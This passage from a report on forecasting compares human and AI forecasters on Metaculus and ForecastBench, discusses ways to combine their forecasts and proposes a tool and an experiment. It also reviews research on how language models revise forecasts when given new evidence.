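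| 0.5 | 10.9 points | 9.8 points | 14% |
| 0.67 | 11.5 points | 10.0 points | 0% |

If the person's and the machine's errors are independent, even a plain average of their forecasts is more accurate than the machine's alone. At an error correlation of 0.5, the average is less accurate than the machine's forecast, and at 0.67 the person's forecast adds nothing. A loss of diversity therefore matters, because people's errors become more like the machine's if they move towards its figure before the forecasts are combined.

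The evidence on diversity is mixed. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that assistants made a crowd's combined forecast worse. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the question-by-question scores of one of the best models and the crowd had a correlation of only 0.3, so the two often did well on different questions.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who does not know how good a machine is. They prove that the person can always gain from using it if its errors tend to run opposite to the person's own and it is known to have at least some connection with the truth. If the errors run in the same direction, a gain is guaranteed only if the machine is better or the person is less accurate.

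They then examined forecasts of 43 social science experiments, where the errors of people and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.22. Combining the two sets of forecasts reduced the error of recalibrated human forecasts by about 3%. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian made its forecasts less accurate, but it lowered the correlation to −0.34 and increased the error reduction from combining to 6%. They also report a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench. That figure is hard to trust, because the human forecasts in their data have over twice the error of forecasting 50% every time.

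A market falls between the two designs, since people trade on their own opinions but can see a price that trading programs have moved. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran such markets in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, where 97 researchers and a set of programs bet on whether 30 published findings had held up when other scientists repeated the studies. Mixed markets had smaller errors than programs alone in four of six fields.

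Three of the fields also had human-only markets. The mixed markets did much worse than these in psychology, about the same in economics and apparently much better in sociology. The sociology result depends on one human-only price, listed as 0.23 beside a prediction that the study would replicate. If that is a misprint for 0.77, the advantage almost disappears. With only five studies in each field, none of these differences is reliable.

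The safest design is for the tool to collect a person's forecast before showing the machine's, save both, and combine them with weights based on past accuracy. People can revise their forecast after seeing the machine's, but the tool keeps the original for comparison. If the machine has been much more accurate on some kind of question, people's time is better spent elsewhere.

### A simple tool and a way to test it

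A small team could build the following in a spreadsheet:

| Stage | What the forecaster enters | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The exact question, the deadline and a private first estimate | Hides all other forecasts until the estimate is saved |
| Base rate | Reference classes, with events and years observed in each | Calculates a probability for the period, with an interval; keeps a dated copy of the data |
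| Evidence | How often it would appear if the event were coming and if not; the original source | Multiplies the odds; flags any source already on the list |
| Time | Whether the risk is steady or concentrated on known dates | Proposes a new figure each month and after each date |
| Review | The date of the next review | Marks the forecast as stale after that date and removes it from the team's average |
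| Trigger | The action threshold and who should act | Emails that person when the forecast crosses it |
| Record | The outcome | Reports scores for first and later forecasts, calibration in three wide groups, and movement divided by the fall in uncertainty |

The tool should propose changes for the forecaster to accept or reject, because a formula that assumes steady risk will be badly wrong before a decisive vote. Anyone who overrides a proposed figure should have to give a reason, since small unexplained adjustments to software forecasts often make them worse. A language model could search for past cases and check whether two articles have the same source. Its own probability should go in a separate column, where it can't influence the forecaster's first estimate.

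An experiment could test the two features most likely to matter, a base rate and help with adjusting forecasts as time passes. Researchers would randomly assign 280 people to four groups of 70, and everyone would enter probabilities and reasons on the same form. One group would get only the form, the second would also see a base rate, the third would instead get time adjustments and review reminders, and the fourth would get all of these. Everyone would forecast the same 40 questions over six months, because letting people choose their questions would make it harder to tell what had improved their scores.

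Half the participants would have each feature, so each comparison would be between two groups of 140. If scores vary as much as they did in the Good Judgment Project, this gives an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.03 in the Brier score. The base rate should mainly improve first forecasts, and the reminders should mainly improve later ones. If participants with reminders made better first forecasts than those without, something other than the reminders would probably be responsible.

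Everyone would enter a private estimate before seeing anything else, which would also let the researchers compare the two designs. For people who then saw a base rate, the researchers could score the private estimate, the revised forecast and a simple average of the private estimate and the base rate. If the average scored best, the tool should combine the two itself. The researchers should also score the base rate adjusted automatically for time, with no human input. If people using the full tool could not beat that, the team could leave routine questions to the software and spend its time on the unusual ones.

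## AI systems that forecast and revise

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that both answered once. How well they revise a forecast over weeks or months is less clear, because the main comparisons do not measure it.

Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024. A team of ten professionals with strong records on the site answers some of the same questions, and Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, the score is:

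score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it 41%. These are the averages per question:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
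| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found a gap between professional forecasters and bots that chance would almost never produce (p = 0.00001). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. The samples are also small. Wilson's spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, covers 99 shared questions, and its result is consistent with anything from a lead of nearly 5 points for the professionals to one of more than 2 for the bots.

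Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of these systems, but he compares such results to exhibition matches. The leading bots are mostly specialised systems built on general models. Alexander estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

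### A human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and half from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best was from the startup Cassi AI, and the others were from xAI and Google DeepMind.

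Systems that are "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters may still differ from them in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one observed 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure is 14% to 16%, a result that could also occur if they were slightly less accurate than the superforecasters. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

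Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to use statistics to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend its forecasters, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and had apparently published no results by early December.

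The objection limits what the July result shows but doesn't refute it. The AI systems also gave only one forecast on each market question, so the benchmark compares single forecasts with single forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were already ahead in a question's first week, but people who updated frequently gained more ground later. ForecastBench doesn't measure that later gain, or any gain that AI systems might make by updating every day with little effort.

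Working alone may have hurt the superforecasters less than Good Judgment suggests, because taking the median of 39 people cancels many individual errors. One reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post complained that comparing a crowd's median with a single model was unfair to the model. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The Metaculus tournaments avoid two of Good Judgment's criticisms, because their human forecasts are new each season and the professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts. But the tournaments do not test long-term updating either. Metaculus says that in spring the professionals had three days for each question, the bots had the last hour and a half, and only the forecasts standing at the close counted toward the scores. In July, Good Judgment could still cite the professionals' large leads in these tournaments,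 but after the spring and summer results it no longer can.

Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. It comes closer to continuous forecasting because it tracked the forecasts as a meeting approached. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%.

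One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. Raising the forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.013 if the cut comes and worsens it by 0.31 if it doesn't, so the change improves the expected score only if the cut is more than 96% likely. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but it describes only two episodes.

### Copying market prices

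Each market question on ForecastBench comes with a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and argues that nobody has established whether the top systems do more than repeat the price.

A high correlation between forecasts and market prices does not prove copying. About half the market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would usually agree with those prices. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

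A better test is whether a forecaster improves on the price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting the supplied price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August, 204 did no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have improved on the price.

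Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown. But that figure compares them with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. The count of 204 is a fairer measure of how many entries failed to beat simply copying the price they were shown.

After Dominus corrected for testing 527 entries, none clearly beat the newer price. The lead held by Cassi's system may still be partly luck. Dominus argues that the system deserves an easier test because the institute had already singled it out, but the institute did so because of its position on the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' result is less affected by this selection problem, though it rests on only 57 market questions.

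Using a market price is sensible for anyone who only wants the most accurate number, but some questions have no market, such as whether a small supplier will go bankrupt. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the competing systems, scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it. A team should therefore test a system on questions without a market before relying on it for such questions. Averaging a system's forecast with a market price it has already used counts the same information twice.

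Comparing published index scores from different months also requires care. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the way the benchmark rescales scores as questions resolve.

### From a question to a probability

A typical forecasting system combines one or more language models with software that organises their work. Cassi's system first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. For the question about the prime minister, the smaller questions might be whether the coalition partner has set a deadline and when parliament votes on the budget. The system then retrieves recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date.

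The next step is to find a base rate and adjust it for the case. De Neufville thinks this is AI's main advantage, because a system can look up historical frequencies for almost every part of a forecast and do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board.

Metaculus gives the simple bots it runs for comparison a prompt of about 30 lines. The instructions are to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario that leads to each answer, then to give extra weight to the status quo and state a probability.

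Finally, the system makes several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus's bots run the same prompt five times. If the five answers for the prime minister were 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 70%, the median would be 35% and the average 40%, because the one unusually high answer affects the median less. Cassi's system uses several models, then has another model review their reasoning and produce the final forecast.

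Combining more forecasts does not always improve accuracy. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. Running one model repeatedly also does not remove errors that its runs share, such as a badly chosen reference class.

The software around the model has become more important. One of Metaculus's simple bots came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best of these bots came 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus also ran eight models in a standard and a longer-reasoning version, and the longer-reasoning version did better every time. Metaculus found no clear winner among the search services.

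### When models read new information

An accurate forecasting system could still respond badly to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested how language models respond to it in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using a method they call EvolveCast. They matched Metaculus questions with news items to make 1,613 pairs. Each model gave a probability as of the question's opening date, then read the news item and gave another as of that item's date. The researchers compared each model's change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

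The researchers tested six models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a version of each that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or no change) in 22% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. The reasoning versions did better than the originals. When the researchers asked only which direction the news should move the forecast, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time.

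The two larger reasoning models did worse when given every news item since the question opened instead of just the latest. Agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter one. When asked only for a direction, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted a rise in 278 cases where the crowd had not moved, up from 221 with a single item. It seems to have treated the number of articles as evidence in itself.

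Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the test. The crowd's change covers everything that happened since the question opened, including the passage of time, while a model in the main test saw only one headline. The models also answered on a ten-point scale, so they could not express small changes. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models revise their forecasts too little, but Jhang points out in a later paper that they do not directly compare the size of the models' changes with the crowd's. The models tested were also small and old, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that now match professionals.

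A model that revises its forecasts more in response to evidence can still be less accurate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a hypothesis. Every model put more probability on the right answer after seeing all the evidence, but the model that responded most strongly to it, Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, had the worst Brier score.

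The wording of evidence also matters. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) described everyday scenes to 15 model set-ups and asked how likely a statement about each scene was. Jhang then gave the models one more sentence, introduced either as "something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". The set-ups ranged from Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and gpt-6.1-sol.

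All 15 models moved their forecasts in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them, the phrase "Someone said" made the change smaller, by 2 to 9 points. In the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

A smaller change is reasonable, because a second-hand report is weaker evidence than an established fact. In the earlier example, learning of the coalition threat only from a newspaper cut the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.9. Jhang had no correct answers to compare the changes with, so the experiment cannot show whether the discount was the right size. But the share of gpt-6.1-sol's changes that went in the wrong direction also rose, from 9% to 12%, and doubt about a source should normally shrink an update without reversing it.

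The form of the question had an even larger effect on some models. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number produced fewer answers near 0% or 100%, but it also cut the average change from 18.6 to 10.7 points for Qwen3-8B and from 25.3 to 22.8 for gpt-6.1-sol. These were not forecasting questions, but if a team rewrites its forecasting prompt between January and February, the forecast may also move even though nothing has happened. The team should run the old and new prompts on the same evidence before switching.

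### Keeping a forecast going

Newer systems record a probability at several points in their research. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DeepForecaster, built from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. After each line of research, the system writes down its current probability, the evidence, what it has searched for and what to check next. It then deletes the raw search results and continues from these notes.

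On 126 Polymarket questions, keeping such notes improved the original model's Brier score (on a 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better) from 0.221 to 0.193 without any training. Training lowered it further to 0.147, but market prices did better, at 0.134. GPT-5.5 scored 0.205 without the notes, so the difference between its score and the others may not reflect model quality alone.

During training, another model, GLM-5.2, graded each stage of the research, including whether the evidence justified changing the probability or leaving it alone. The training did not use the questions' outcomes. Chai and colleagues had examined 150 research runs by leading AI agents and found that runs with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them, so rewarding correct outcomes alone would have rewarded some bad reasoning.

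DeepForecaster's scores generally improved from its first recorded forecast to its last. In one case, it changed its forecast after checking whether a reported high in Airbnb's price fell within the dates the question covered. The system made these revisions within a single session as it found information that already existed, so they do not show how it would revise a forecast over several months as events unfolded.

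*AlphaBet* (2026) describes an agent with stricter record-keeping. The agent must state its full forecast before each search result arrives. It must then explain how the result changes the forecast, or why it doesn't, for example because the result repeats an earlier source. Its instructions also forbid inventing likelihood ratios to make an update look Bayesian. A record like this lets a person check each change against the evidence that prompted it.

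A team that simply reruns a system every day faces another problem, because the answers vary even without news. If they vary randomly by about 5 points around the right figure, each new forecast adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to movement on average, which comes to 0.5 over 100 days. A rational forecast that starts at an 18% chance of the prime minister leaving office should have a total movement of only about 0.148.

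This noise worsens the daily Brier score by only 0.005, but it could be expensive for the firm that buys protection when the forecast is above 30%. If the right figure is steady at 28%, a single run will exceed 30% on about a third of days. Averaging five independent runs cuts the extra movement to a fifth. The team could also give the system its previous forecast and reasons and ask what has changed, and occasionally run it afresh in case the old forecast was wrong.

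To plan ahead and set triggers, the firm might ask a conditional question, such as how likely the prime minister is to leave if the coalition partner quits the cabinet. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

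Good Judgment has proposed a contest that would properly test how people and AI systems revise their forecasts over different periods, using questions from real decision-makers. If the organisers scored the forecasts every day and measured how they moved as well as how accurate they were, they could distinguish a system that only makes good initial forecasts from one that also responds well to news.
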